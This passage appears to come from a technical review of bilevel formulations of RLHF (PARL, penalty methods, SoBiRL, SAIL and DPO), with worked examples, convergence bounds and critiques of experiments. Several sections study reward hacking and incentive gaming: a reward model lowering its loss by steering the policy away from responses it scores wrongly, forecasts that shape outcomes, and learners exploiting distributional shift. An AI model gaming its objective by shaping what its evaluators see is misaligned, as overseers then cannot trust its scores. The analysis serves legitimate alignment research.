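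The hypergradient shows the same thing. At the true gap, its fitting term is zero and its policy-response term, as a derivative of the loss, is +0.052, so gradient descent reduces a gap that was already correct.

A weaker KL penalty increases the distortion. At β = 0.25, the true reward would make the policy write the better response 99.97% of the time, but the bilevel loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.36, which gives 81%. Flattening the reward affects the policy as a larger KL penalty would. The policy that writes the better response 75% of the time at β = 1 is the one the true reward would produce at a β of about 1.85. An experiment that compares PARL with the sequential pipeline at the same β could therefore find less overoptimization only because PARL's reward is flatter. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would help to rule that out.

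The sequential pipeline works in this case. Both responses appear equally often in its training data, the reward model fits a gap of 2, and retraining leaves that gap unchanged. More generally, if the reward model can represent the true reward and labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward minimizes the loss on every possible pair, so it stays optimal whichever pairs the policy produces and is performatively stable. Finite data can still leave rare responses badly scored, and once the policy stops producing a response, it won't supply the comparisons needed to correct that response's score.

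*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that, under squared loss, retraining picks out the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when the model's own influence is stronger. In RLHF, this part corresponds to people's preferences between two given responses, as long as exposure to the policy doesn't alter them.

### Leaving out identical pairs

Excluding comparisons between identical responses fixes this problem when there are only two possible responses, because every remaining pair contains both and the loss is lowest at the true reward gap. But real policies often write different responses of equal quality, and the exclusion doesn't remove those pairs.

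Suppose there are three possible responses, two good ones with the same true reward and a bad one 2 points below them. The reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and pairs of identical responses are left out. If the reward model scores the good responses equally, the bilevel loss is 0.623 when it uses the true gap of 2 and 0.583 when it uses a gap of 1. The wrong gap gets the lower loss because it makes the policy write the bad response more often, which reduces the share of pairs with two good responses from 79% to 58%. The preference in those pairs is a coin flip, so the reward model can't predict it better than chance.

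A reward model can lower the bilevel loss further by underrating one of the good responses. If it scores the first good response at 2, the bad one at 0 and the second good one at −4, the loss falls to 0.420, although the reward model now ranks one of the two best responses last. The policy almost never writes that response, so annotators rarely get the chance to contradict its score. PARL's objective favors policies whose outputs are easy to tell apart, and the outputs of a policy that always gives good answers may be hard to tell apart.

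### An incentive that ordinary retraining hides

Log loss normally encourages honesty because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) shows that this guarantee fails when a forecast can influence the outcome. For every strictly proper rule, there is a case in which exactly one forecast would prove accurate once announced, yet another forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, although performatively stable forecasts are honest.

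Their example of a bank run shows that honesty isn't sufficient either. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. The expected log loss is 0.67 for the 60% forecast and 0.33 for either of the others, so minimizing it favors a more certain outcome but gives no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

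Like a forecaster whose predictions influence the outcome, a reward model in RLHF can improve its score without becoming more accurate. The forecaster can do this by changing the answer to a fixed question, and the reward model by changing which questions people answer.

An experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) suggests why iterated RLHF doesn't have this problem. A learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction of each for the current step is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the other's variation at the next step, which lowers later losses. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't exploit this, since each update depended only on the current loss. With the same loss function, they often did exploit it once population-based training was added. This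 is an outer loop that runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

The incentive was there from the start, but only the outer loop could detect it. PARL's policy-response term has a similar role. Chakraborty and colleagues consider it an error for iterated RLHF to treat its comparisons as fixed, but treating them as fixed also prevents the fitting step from lowering the loss by changing what the policy will write.

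Krueger and colleagues don't consider such shifts bad in themselves. A working collision alarm, for example, prevents the crashes it predicts. RLHF is also meant to change the policy's outputs. The problem is only that predictability is a poor guide to which change is best.

### Could the same pressure be useful exploration?

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) view the extra term more favorably in *SAIL*. They express the reward in terms of the policy, and the term then pushes the policy toward preferred and rejected responses that are "as diverse as possible". They regard this as efficient exploration.

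The two-response example partly supports them. Mixed pairs receive 21 of every 100 labels at the true gap and 37 at a gap of 1.1, so the same number of labels gives about 1.8 times as much information about the gap. Pressure toward contrast can restore comparisons that are lost when a policy nearly collapses onto one response. This is most useful early in training, when labels are scarce and the reward model is still far from correct.

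But this pressure persists as uncertainty falls, whereas exploration normally fades. Even with unlimited labels, the two-response loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1. To benefit from the exploration without keeping the error, engineers could reduce the term's weight over time, or use it only to collect data and then fit the final reward model by ordinary maximum likelihood.

The term also favors a particular kind of diversity, a clear contrast between good and bad responses. An information-seeking method would usually query people on pairs where the reward model is unsure, but those pairs have a low expected likelihood, so PARL's objective tends to steer away from them. In the example with two good responses, the objective is higher for a pair that contrasts good with bad, and it increases if the policy drops one of the good responses altogether. The exploration argument is therefore convincing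 when the alternative is near-identical pairs, but much weaker when the alternative is a close comparison between different responses.

### When no reward model is right

So far we have assumed that the reward model can represent the true reward. Real reward models may not be able to, and then no parameter setting is best on every pair. The model has to make errors somewhere, and it may be useful to choose one whose errors fall on responses that the resulting policy rarely produces.

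Experiments by Gauthier and colleagues give some evidence that this matters. With small neural networks, iterated RLHF was particularly likely to collapse when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true utility. The result shows a weakness of retraining, but it doesn't directly support PARL's objective because their remedy makes the policy the leader.

This calculation, also original, adapts the three-response example from the start of the discussion to test that objective. A, B and C still have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The reward model's only input is the amount of confident detail in a response. B has none, A has one unit and C has three, most of it invented. The score is w times that amount, so w = 1 gives the original scores of 1, 0 and 3. No value of w puts A above both B and C. The calculation uses β = 0.5, assumes unlimited labels and includes identical pairs.

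| How w is chosen | w | A | B | C | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Sequential pipeline | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Retraining on the latest pairs only, high phase | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Retraining on the latest pairs only, low phase | −0.75 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Retraining on all pairs so far, eventual value | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
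| PARL's objective | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Highest mean true reward | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

Retraining the reward model on only the latest pairs makes it alternate between rewarding and penalizing detail. The first reward model rewards detail, so the policy writes C 20% of the time. Labelers reject C, and the next reward model penalizes detail so heavily that the policy goes back to B. The new comparisons then no longer include C, so the next reward model favors detail again and the policy returns to C. Eventually the process alternates between the two phases in the table, both much worse than no training. There is a fixed point at w = 0.26, but it is unstable, because small departures from it roughly double and change sign each round.

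PARL's objective avoids the cycle. Optimizing it gives a modest weight, because a larger one would fill the comparisons with C, which the reward model predicts badly. In this example, penalizing hard-to-predict data does protect the policy from the reward model's errors on C, and anticipating the policy's response works better than both the sequential pipeline and the simplest form of retraining.

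Keeping the old comparisons also solves the problem, and it needs no hypergradient. The pooled data change less each round, so w approaches the stable point, where the true reward is slightly higher than at PARL's choice. A different set of responses could reverse that difference. But the example shows that a fair test of PARL should compare it with a strong version of iterated RLHF, since beating a version that discards its old data is only weak evidence for PARL.

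### Judging by results

The last row of the table uses a different upper-level objective, which judges w by the true reward that the trained policy earns. PARL's general form allows this by replacing the likelihood of the labels with the designer's own utility. The policy may still respond to the reward in unexpected ways, but the reward model no longer scores better just by making the policy's outputs easier to predict. In the two-response example, the true reward minus the KL penalty is highest when the learned gap equals the true gap of 2.

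Measuring the utility is realistic for a robot whose task has a clear but rare success signal, as in reward shaping. It is harder for an open-ended assistant, because people would have to judge the results. They could compare each new policy's responses with a fixed set of reference responses, and the upper level could count how often the policy wins. This uses human labels to measure the quality of the policy's responses instead of the reward model's accuracy, but it needs new labels whenever the policy changes substantially.

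### Judging by human data collected in advance

A cheaper option is to judge the trained policy on a fixed set of human data. Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, does this with preference pairs. The upper level minimizes

loss(ν) = −E[ log σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ) ],

where π is the policy trained on reward r_ν. The loss is low when that policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The pairs stay the same whatever ν is, so the hypergradient has no term for changing the data. The reward parameters affect the loss only by changing the policy's probabilities.

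Jia wanted a reward model that works on new domains without new preference labels. The method is a form of meta-learning, in which training repeatedly simulates adapting to a new domain. Each round starts with a policy already trained to imitate text from one domain. The algorithm updates this policy through a series of gradient steps on that text, weighting each example by exp(r/β). It then evaluates the resulting policy on the domain's preference pairs and differentiates back through the steps to improve the reward model. For an unseen domain, it freezes the reward model and trains a policy on that domain's text alone.

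The tests used Flan-T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters. In one task, the model completed Amazon reviews with positive sentiment. It was trained on three product domains and tested on the fourth, and GPT-4 wrote the preference pairs. In the other task, it answered Reddit questions from 18 subject areas, with three held out at a time. On held-out domains, the policy gave the preferred response a higher length-adjusted probability 86% of the time for reviews and 75% for answers. GPT-4 also compared the policy's Reddit answers with the ones people had preferred. The bilevel method won 67% of these comparisons, averaged over the 18 subjects, and came first in every subject. The best sequential version, which fitted a reward model to the same training domains and then ran PPO on the test domain, won 60%, and imitation alone won 55%.

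Jia also trained a policy directly on the upper-level loss, without a reward model. Its win rate was only 54%, so the benefit didn't come from the loss alone. But the experiment tests a shift between subjects, which differs from the shift caused by increasingly optimizing a policy. Jia doesn't track true quality against learned reward as optimization increases, so the results provide little evidence about overoptimization.

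Fixed pairs also bring back the original coverage problem. The loss compares probabilities of responses already in the dataset, and a policy can rank them all correctly while often writing something that no pair contains. If C never appears in the held-out data, the upper level can't directly detect that the policy has started producing it. PARL's fresh pairs would reveal C, but its objective can be improved by changing which pairs appear. Held-out pairs remove that incentive but test the policy on an older distribution.

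In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) use held-out examples without preference labels. The upper level chooses the reward that makes the trained policy assign the highest likelihood to real data. The lower level trains the policy on that reward plus an entropy bonus with weight λ.

This upper level penalizes a policy that is too narrow, as a simple case shows. Suppose the real outputs y follow a normal distribution with variance s², and the reward for an output ŷ is −u(ŷ − y)². An entropy bonus with weight λ keeps the policy from concentrating on a single point, and the best policy has variance λ/(2u). Likelihood is highest when this variance equals s², so the best reward has u = λ/(2s²). A larger u would make the policy overconfident, and real data outside its narrow range would have a very low likelihood. Benechehab and colleagues prove the general version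 for several dimensions. In a synthetic test, their bilevel solver found a value of u close to the predicted one.

The other results are mixed. On two classification datasets, replacing ordinary likelihood training with the reward suggested by the theory raised accuracy from 79.8% to 82.0% and from 48.6% to 52.4%. Those runs used an estimate based on the formula instead of solving the bilevel problem. Another experiment used the solver to predict the movements of a simulated running robot on three datasets. Its squared error was a third to a half that of ordinary likelihood training, but its likelihood was clearly worse, even though likelihood was the upper-level objective. None of the experiments used a language model or human preferences.

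The likelihood of human data is also a limited goal, because a policy that perfectly reproduces the source of the data can't score any higher. The summarization policy of Stiennon and colleagues did better than its human-written references, and an upper level based on the likelihood of those references would have penalized it for departing from them.

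## How is the nested problem solved, and does solving it help on control tasks?

PARL's hypergradient gives the direction in which to change the reward model, but computing it exactly requires fully training a policy on the current reward and inverting a very large Hessian. A-PARL approximates both steps. Penalty methods replace the Hessian with a comparison of two nearby policies, and methods with an entropy bonus replace it with a formula. The experiments on learning from preferences all use simulated robots or Atari games, where a program can compute the true reward and use it to label as many pairs as needed.

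### Differentiating through the trained policy

A-PARL, the algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues designed for PARL, is a loop within a loop. Each round starts from the current reward parameters ν:

1. Take K policy-gradient steps on the reward r_ν. The resulting parameters θ_K stand in for the true optimum θ*(ν).
2. Sample pairs of trajectories from this policy and label them.
3. Estimate the Hessian and the mixed derivative at θ_K, and compute the hypergradient as if θ_K were the optimum.
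4. Move ν one step along the hypergradient.

Over T rounds, the convergence theorem bounds the average squared length of the hypergradient by a constant divided by T. A short hypergradient means only that no small change to the reward model would help much, which can also be true at a poor local optimum. The theorem also requires K to grow over the rounds, because error from incomplete policy training carries over into the reward update.

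The 1/T result is a bound in terms of rounds, though Chakraborty and colleagues call it a bound on sample complexity. They assume exact values for every gradient and second derivative (oracle access), whereas in practice these come from noisy samples. The theorem therefore does not show how many trajectories or labels A-PARL needs.

The paper's formula for the Hessian is also incomplete. Differentiating an expected reward twice produces one term with the second derivative of the log-probabilities and another with the square of their first derivative, but the paper keeps only the first term. For a policy that chooses between two actions, with log-odds θ and probability p for the better one, which earns Δ more, the true second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)Δ. The paper's formula gives −p(1 − p) times the mean reward. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes this value, even though it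 cannot affect the policy. The error matters most in an appendix, where the argument that common policies have a well-behaved Hessian starts from the incomplete formula.

### The dispute over strong convexity

Shen and colleagues write that PARL requires a strongly convex lower-level problem, and Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) say the same in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*. Chakraborty and colleagues, however, describe their own setting as one "without lower level strong convexity". They assume a unique optimum, Hessian eigenvalues that stay at least a fixed distance from zero, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the squared slope at any point to be at least proportional to the remaining gap to the optimum. This rules out flat spots short of the optimum without requiring the problem to be convex. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026),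 in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, also list PARL's requirements as PL plus conditions on the Hessian.

The eigenvalue condition is much stronger than it looks, though. At a maximum no direction curves upward, and the condition excludes flat directions, so every eigenvalue there is negative. Eigenvalues change continuously as θ changes. Since they can't pass through zero, they must be negative everywhere else too, and the objective is a dome after all. (In one dimension, a hill that levels off at its foot has an inflection point, where the curvature is zero. The condition forbids that.)

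But expected reward can't form such a dome over an unbounded parameter space, because a dome with a minimum curvature falls without limit, while bounded rewards keep expected reward bounded. So the assumptions can hold only in some region around the optimum. On that reading, PARL needs strong convexity only locally. Its critics are right that it relies on strong convexity, though Chakraborty and colleagues correctly say that they never assume it for the whole problem.

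A KL penalty can supply the local curvature, but that curvature may be very small. In the earlier example with two responses and a true reward gap of 2, the curvature at the optimum is −βp(1 − p), where p is the better response's share. This equals −0.105 at β = 1 and −0.00008 at β = 0.25. The mixed derivative shrinks too, so the ratio of the two, which the hypergradient uses, has a moderate size of 4 at β = 0.25. But the ratio is hard to estimate from samples, because both derivatives depend on the worse response, which the policy produces only about once in 3,000 samples.

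### Penalizing a policy that falls short

Shen and colleagues get rid of the constraint that the policy be optimal. They let the reward parameters ν and the policy parameters θ move together to minimize

F(ν, θ) = f(ν, θ) + λ p(ν, θ),

where f is the upper-level loss, here the Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own pairs. The penalty p is zero when the policy is optimal for the current reward and positive otherwise.

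They offer two choices of p. The value penalty is the gap between the highest achievable value and the policy's value, where value is total discounted reward minus any regularizer. The Bellman penalty is the average, over states, of how much value the policy loses through its choice of action in each state, assuming it acts optimally afterwards. When a language model's whole response is treated as a single action and there is a KL regularizer, both penalties equal β KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the best policy for the current reward.

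With the value penalty, the required λ grows like 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated shortfall from the best value. If the upper-level loss never exceeds 1 in size and the policy must come within 0.01 of the best value, λ = 200 is enough. The Bellman penalty needs λ ≥ L/√(τδ), where L limits how fast the upper-level loss changes with the policy and τ is the weight of the regularizer. If L and τ are both 1, λ = 10 is enough for a tolerance of 0.01, but that tolerance applies to the Bellman gap rather than the value.

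Each round of the algorithm first trains a separate benchmark policy to near-optimality on the current reward. It then moves ν and θ one step down the gradient of F. For the reward parameters, the gradient of the value penalty is

E_benchmark[ Σ_h γ^h ∇_ν r_ν(s_h, a_h) ] − E_π[ Σ_h γ^h ∇_ν r_ν(s_h, a_h) ],

so descending it raises the scores of what the penalized policy does relative to what the benchmark does. There are no second derivatives anywhere.

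The penalty method still accounts for the policy-response term. Because the penalty is finite, the penalized policy differs slightly from the benchmark, in the direction that lowers the upper-level loss. This difference is roughly proportional to 1/λ, and multiplying it by λ recovers the missing part of the hypergradient. For example, suppose a policy θ has value νθ − θ², the upper-level loss is (θ − 1)²/2, and ν = 1. The best θ is 0.5, and the exact hypergradient is −0.25. With λ = 10, the penalized θ is 0.524, and subtracting it from 0.5 and multiplying by λ gives −0.238. With λ = 100, the penalized θ is 0.5025, and the same calculation gives −0.249.

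The estimate improves as λ grows, but it becomes harder to measure. At λ = 100 the two policies differ by only 0.0025, and multiplying by λ magnifies any sampling noise in that difference a hundredfold. A larger λ also requires smaller steps, because it makes F curve more sharply. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Shen and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of F falls to ε after about λ/ε rounds, each with about log(λ²/ε) steps of training for the benchmark policy.

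### A formula from the entropy bonus

Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, need neither a Hessian nor a penalty. They give the policy an entropy bonus with weight τ. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/τ), where Q* is the expected future reward, bonuses included, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

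∇_ν log π*(a|s) = (1/τ) · ( ∇_ν Q*(s, a) − ∇_ν V*(s) ),

where V*(s) is the optimal value of the state before the choice of action. This is the many-step version, mentioned earlier, of the shortcut for policies with a KL penalty.

Both gradients on the right are discounted sums of reward gradients, so a program can estimate the policy's response by running the policy and adding up the discounted reward gradients along the way. The proof relies on V* being the fixed point of an update that shrinks errors by the discount factor each time, which guarantees that V* has a derivative. It makes no assumption about the shape of the policy's objective.

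Their main algorithm, SoBiRL, needs about 1/ε rounds to bring the squared hypergradient down to ε, the same order as A-PARL. They point out that Shen and colleagues' method is slower by the factor λ, which has to grow at least as fast as 1/√ε. They also prove that about ε^(−3.5) samples in total are enough for a version that works from sampled trajectories. The theory again covers only finitely many states and actions, with the policy stored as a table of probabilities. The factor 1/τ is also a practical concern, because a weak bonus amplifies the noise in the policy-response term.

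### Counting samples

A table cannot hold a robot's continuous states or every possible context for a language model. Gaur and colleagues (2025) extend the penalty idea to continuous states and actions. Each round trains one policy on the reward alone and another on the reward combined with a small multiple of the upper-level objective, then uses the difference between them to update the reward model. They prove a bound of about ε^(−3) samples, so halving ε multiplies the bound by eight. The proof assumes that the PL condition holds with the same constant for every reward model that training might produce.

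The 2026 paper by Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal shows that this assumption can fail even for smooth policies that give every action a positive probability. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with log-odds θ³. At θ = 0 it chooses each half the time, and the slope of its objective is zero whatever rewards the actions earn, because the derivative of θ³ is zero there. The policy is stuck there even though it isn't optimal, and adding a KL penalty doesn't change that.

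A strong enough KL penalty and a condition on the initial policy provide the needed curvature, replacing the PL assumption. Evaluating the two nearby policies on the same trajectories, suitably reweighted, also reduces the noise problem. The errors largely cancel, so the noise in the difference shrinks along with the difference itself. This lowers the bound to about ε^(−2). The policy is a multilayer network, but its weights can move only near their starting values and along a fixed number of directions, however wide the network is. If the policy leaves the safe region, the algorithm stops and returns the initial reward model.

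*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, by Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), evaluates the upper-level objective at the policy a fixed training algorithm returns, rather than at the optimal policy. This is closer to practice, where engineers stop training long before the optimum. The policy must also satisfy a constraint, such as a limit on a learned safety cost.

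Saxena and Aggarwal differentiate through training without working back through its steps. They replace each reward the training algorithm receives with a random one that has the same average. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 62.5% and −2 otherwise. The reward parameters then affect training only through these probabilities, so the gradient can be computed from the probability of the whole training run. Longer runs contain more random draws, which makes the gradient noisier. Reaching accuracy ε at both levels takes about ε^(−8) samples, so halving ε would take 256 times as many. This bound is far from practical, though it isn't a proven minimum.

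| Method | How it captures the policy's response | Where the guarantee applies | Main condition on the policy's problem | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PARL (Chakraborty and colleagues) | inverse Hessian | exact derivatives | PL, unique optimum, Hessian eigenvalues away from zero | 1/ε rounds |
| Shen and colleagues | value or Bellman penalty | finite states and actions | regularizer that makes the best policy unique | λ/ε rounds, times a logarithm |
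| Yang and colleagues, sampled version | formula from the entropy bonus | finite states and actions | entropy bonus | ε^(−3.5) samples |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | difference between two policies | continuous states and actions | uniform PL | ε^(−3) samples |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2026 | the same, on shared trajectories | continuous states, finite actions | strong KL penalty, policy near its starting point | ε^(−2) samples |
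| Saxena and Aggarwal | probability of the training run | continuous states, finite actions, constraints | every parameter direction changes the policy | ε^(−8) samples |

The costs are not strictly comparable, since each theorem drives a slightly different quantity toward zero.

### Where large neural networks break the assumptions

Ordinary networks have redundant parameters. In a network of rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Any optimum therefore lies on a curve of equally good ones, along which the objective has zero curvature. A-PARL requires a unique optimum and a Hessian without zero eigenvalues, and such a network can have neither. Saxena and Aggarwal's condition also fails, because moving along the curve doesn't change the policy.

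Penalty methods handle this redundancy better because they compare the behavior of two policies, which is the same for all equivalent parameter settings. But they still need a benchmark policy that is close to optimal, and no known result guarantees that ordinary training of a large network finds one. The entropy formula has a similar weakness when a network can't represent the best policy.

The low-dimensional region in the 2026 analysis by Gaur and colleagues comes closest to a theory for neural policies. It resembles light fine-tuning, in which a model stays near its starting point. But overoptimization becomes serious when the policy moves far from the reference, where the guarantee no longer holds. For large networks, evidence for these algorithms therefore has to come from experiments.

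### PARL on simulated robots

Chakraborty and colleagues compared A-PARL with existing methods on three tasks. In Walker, from the DeepMind Control suite, a two-legged robot learns to move forward without falling. In DoorOpen and ButtonPress, from the Meta-World collection, a robot arm opens a door or presses a button whose position varies. A program replaced the human labeler. It generally selected trajectories with a higher true reward, but the researchers built in human-like faults such as mistakes and short-sightedness.

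The baselines were PEBBLE, a 2021 method that repeatedly collects comparisons and retrains its reward model, and PEBBLE combined with SURF, which adds unlabeled data and data augmentation. Both are forms of iterated RLHF, so the experiment tests whether a bilevel method does better than repeated sequential training. The researchers also trained a policy on the true reward as an upper limit. Averaged over five random seeds, A-PARL earned a higher true return than both baselines and approached the upper limit sooner. Chakraborty and colleagues report that it needed up to 63% fewer samples.

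Several details weaken the conclusion that anticipating the policy's response caused this. The 63% is a best case. The researchers limited the augmentation that SURF could use, and they acknowledge that more or better augmentation could improve SURF's results significantly. According to an appendix, they also used first-order approximations, so the algorithm in the experiments is not quite the one in the theorem. The main comparison doesn't include a run of A-PARL with the policy-response term set to zero and everything else unchanged, which would isolate that term's effect.

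The only evidence on reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, is one visual comparison. After half a million environment steps, images show A-PARL's arm opening the door and PEBBLE's arm getting stuck. PEBBLE's policy might be exploiting a faulty reward, or it might have learned less by that point. Plotting the learned reward against the true return over training would distinguish the two, and this is easy with simulated labelers because the true return is always available. The main plots show only the true return, so they measure how fast each method learns but don't test for overoptimization.

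An earlier robotics method, *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), also used implicit differentiation to learn rewards from preferences, so PARL's claim to be the first bilevel formulation of RLHF is debatable. Meta-Reward-Net's upper-level objective measures whether the value estimates trained on a reward rank the labeled pairs correctly. This trains the reward model with the learner's response in view but treats the pairs as given, so the results don't test the effect of the reward on which pairs people see, which is the distinctive part of PARL.

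### Penalty methods on games

Shen and colleagues first tested their method without human feedback, on ten randomly generated games between a leader and a follower. Each game had 100 states and five actions per player. With either penalty, the leader earned more reward than when each player simply improved its own reward step by step. This is unsurprising, because the leader in these games has a real reward of its own and can gain by anticipating the follower's response. The experiments used λ = 2 for the value penalty and λ = 7 for the Bellman penalty, far less than the theory requires for high accuracy.

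The next experiments applied RLHF to three Atari games, with the procedure of Christiano and colleagues as the baseline. A program labeled pairs of 25-step clips by their true game score. Training began with 576 labeled pairs, added 16 more each time the reward model was updated, and kept the latest 3,000. The baseline also received new comparisons throughout training, so this too is a test against iterated RLHF.

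On Seaquest the two methods ended at a similar level, though the baseline was less stable. On BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man the penalty method scored higher and became comparable to a policy trained on the true game score. However, Shen and colleagues found learning "very sensitive" to the weight of the upper-level loss in the policy's update, which they started at 0.001 and reduced during training. They generally chose the value that made the upper-level loss converge stably. The baseline has no such setting, so some of the penalty method's advantage may come from tuning.

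### Higher scores from a worse predictor

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with three Atari games and three simulated robots. Every preference-based method received 3,000 labeled pairs in total. The table gives the true return, averaged over five seeds. HPGD is another bilevel method, published by Thoma and colleagues in 2024. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained here on the true reward.

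| Task | Christiano and colleagues' procedure | Penalty method | HPGD | SoBiRL | SAC on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,125 ± 433 | 6,798 ± 784 | 7,504 ± 1,864 | 8,460 ± 1,989 | 9,780 ± 1,877 |
| Seaquest | 562 ± 38 | 651 ± 25 | 728 ± 58 | 747 ± 16 | 891 ± 31 |
| Space Invaders | 484 ± 27 | 554 ± 33 | 602 ± 36 | 596 ± 24 | 784 ± 57 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,467 ± 424 | 4,023 ± 312 | 3,976 ± 476 | 4,284 ± 363 | 5,770 ± 765 |
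| Walker2d | 2,389 ± 102 | 2,258 ± 128 | 2,488 ± 224 | 2,996 ± 97 | 4,553 ± 23 |
| Hopper | 2,456 ± 457 | 2,799 ± 156 | 2,803 ± 355 | 2,812 ± 218 | 2,208 ± 18 |

With the same number of labels, SoBiRL beat Christiano and colleagues' alternating procedure on all six tasks, by 15% to 38%. The three bilevel methods beat that procedure in 17 of 18 comparisons, though some of the differences, such as those on Hopper, are small relative to the variation between seeds. Yang and colleagues describe SoBiRL as on a par with SAC, which is generous, because SAC was ahead on five of the six tasks and by about half on Walker2d.

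It is less clear why SoBiRL's policy was better. On BeamRider, the reward model from Christiano and colleagues' procedure predicted about 85% of preferences correctly. SoBiRL's predicted about 54% (guessing would get 50%), even though the upper level is supposed to reward predicting preferences. SoBiRL's better policy apparently didn't come from a reward model that had learned more about which clips the labeler prefers.

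Yang and colleagues attribute this to the two parts of the hypergradient. The fitting term makes the reward model agree with the labels, and they argue that the policy-response term helps explore for rewards that lead to a better policy. But both terms are parts of the gradient of the labels' likelihood, and that likelihood doesn't measure how good the policy is, so any improvement in the policy from the policy-response term would be a side effect. A large, noisy term could also keep the reward model changing, which might help a game-playing policy explore even if the direction of the changes carried little information.

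The gap in accuracy could be misleading if each reward model was tested on clips from its own policy, because the better policy's clips may have been more alike and harder to rank. Even so, 54% accuracy is weak evidence that the bilevel method fixed the distribution mismatch, since a reward model fitted to the policy's own outputs should be accurate on them.

The comparison with Christiano and colleagues' procedure also comes closest to isolating the effect of the policy-response term, because that procedure trains the reward model with the fitting term alone. A cleaner test would run SoBiRL twice with identical code, once with the policy-response term and once with random noise of the same size in its place. If the scores stayed the same, the benefit would come from exploration rather than from anticipating the policy's response.

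## How is the nested problem made workable for language models, and what did tests find?

The algorithms tested on robots and games don't scale easily to language models. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian in PARL's hypergradient would fill 128 million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Software can avoid storing the matrix by computing its product with one vector at a time, which takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Repeating this many times gives an approximate answer, but it is unreliable when it comes from sampled responses and the objective is nearly flat in many directions, as it is for large networks. Both the hypergradient and the penalty methods also need a nearly optimal policy, so each small update to the reward model would take something close to a complete RLHF run.

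Two methods, SAIL and AIHF, get around this by using the closed-form solution for the best policy under a KL penalty. SAIL uses it to remove the reward model, while AIHF keeps the reward model and uses the solution to calculate how the policy responds to it.

### Reading the reward off the policy

The closed-form solution gives the best policy for any reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

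r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

A response's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training multiplied its probability, plus a constant for each prompt. In the three-response example at β = 1, training multiplied A's probability by 1.33 and C's by 9.8. The logarithms of these factors differ by 2, which is how much higher C's score from the reward model was than A's.

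The constant is impractical to compute, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. Substituting the log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss,

−E[ log σ(m) ], where m = β log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ].

The margin m is the policy's implicit reward for the preferred response minus its implicit reward for the other. DPO minimizes this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For each pair, training pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the other down, with weight β σ(−m), so the pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get the most weight.

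Ding and colleagues make the same substitution in PARL's objective, with a KL penalty in the lower level. The policy that supplies the pairs is then π_θ itself, and SAIL's problem becomes

choose θ to maximize J(θ) = E[ log σ(m) ], where both responses come from π_θ.

The lower level has disappeared, along with its training loop and its Hessian.

### The extra gradient term

As in PARL, the gradient has two parts:

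∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log σ(m) ] + E[ log σ(m) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) + ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ].

The first part is the DPO gradient on fresh samples. The second is PARL's policy-response term, rewritten for a policy that contains its own reward. Online DPO, which generates and labels new pairs during training, uses only the first part, so comparing SAIL with it would show whether anticipating the policy's response helps.

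Once the pairs exist, the second part adds almost no computation because it reuses gradients that DPO already needs. Every pair lowers the probability of both its responses, and badly predicted pairs lower it most. This creates the incentive toward easy comparisons described earlier.

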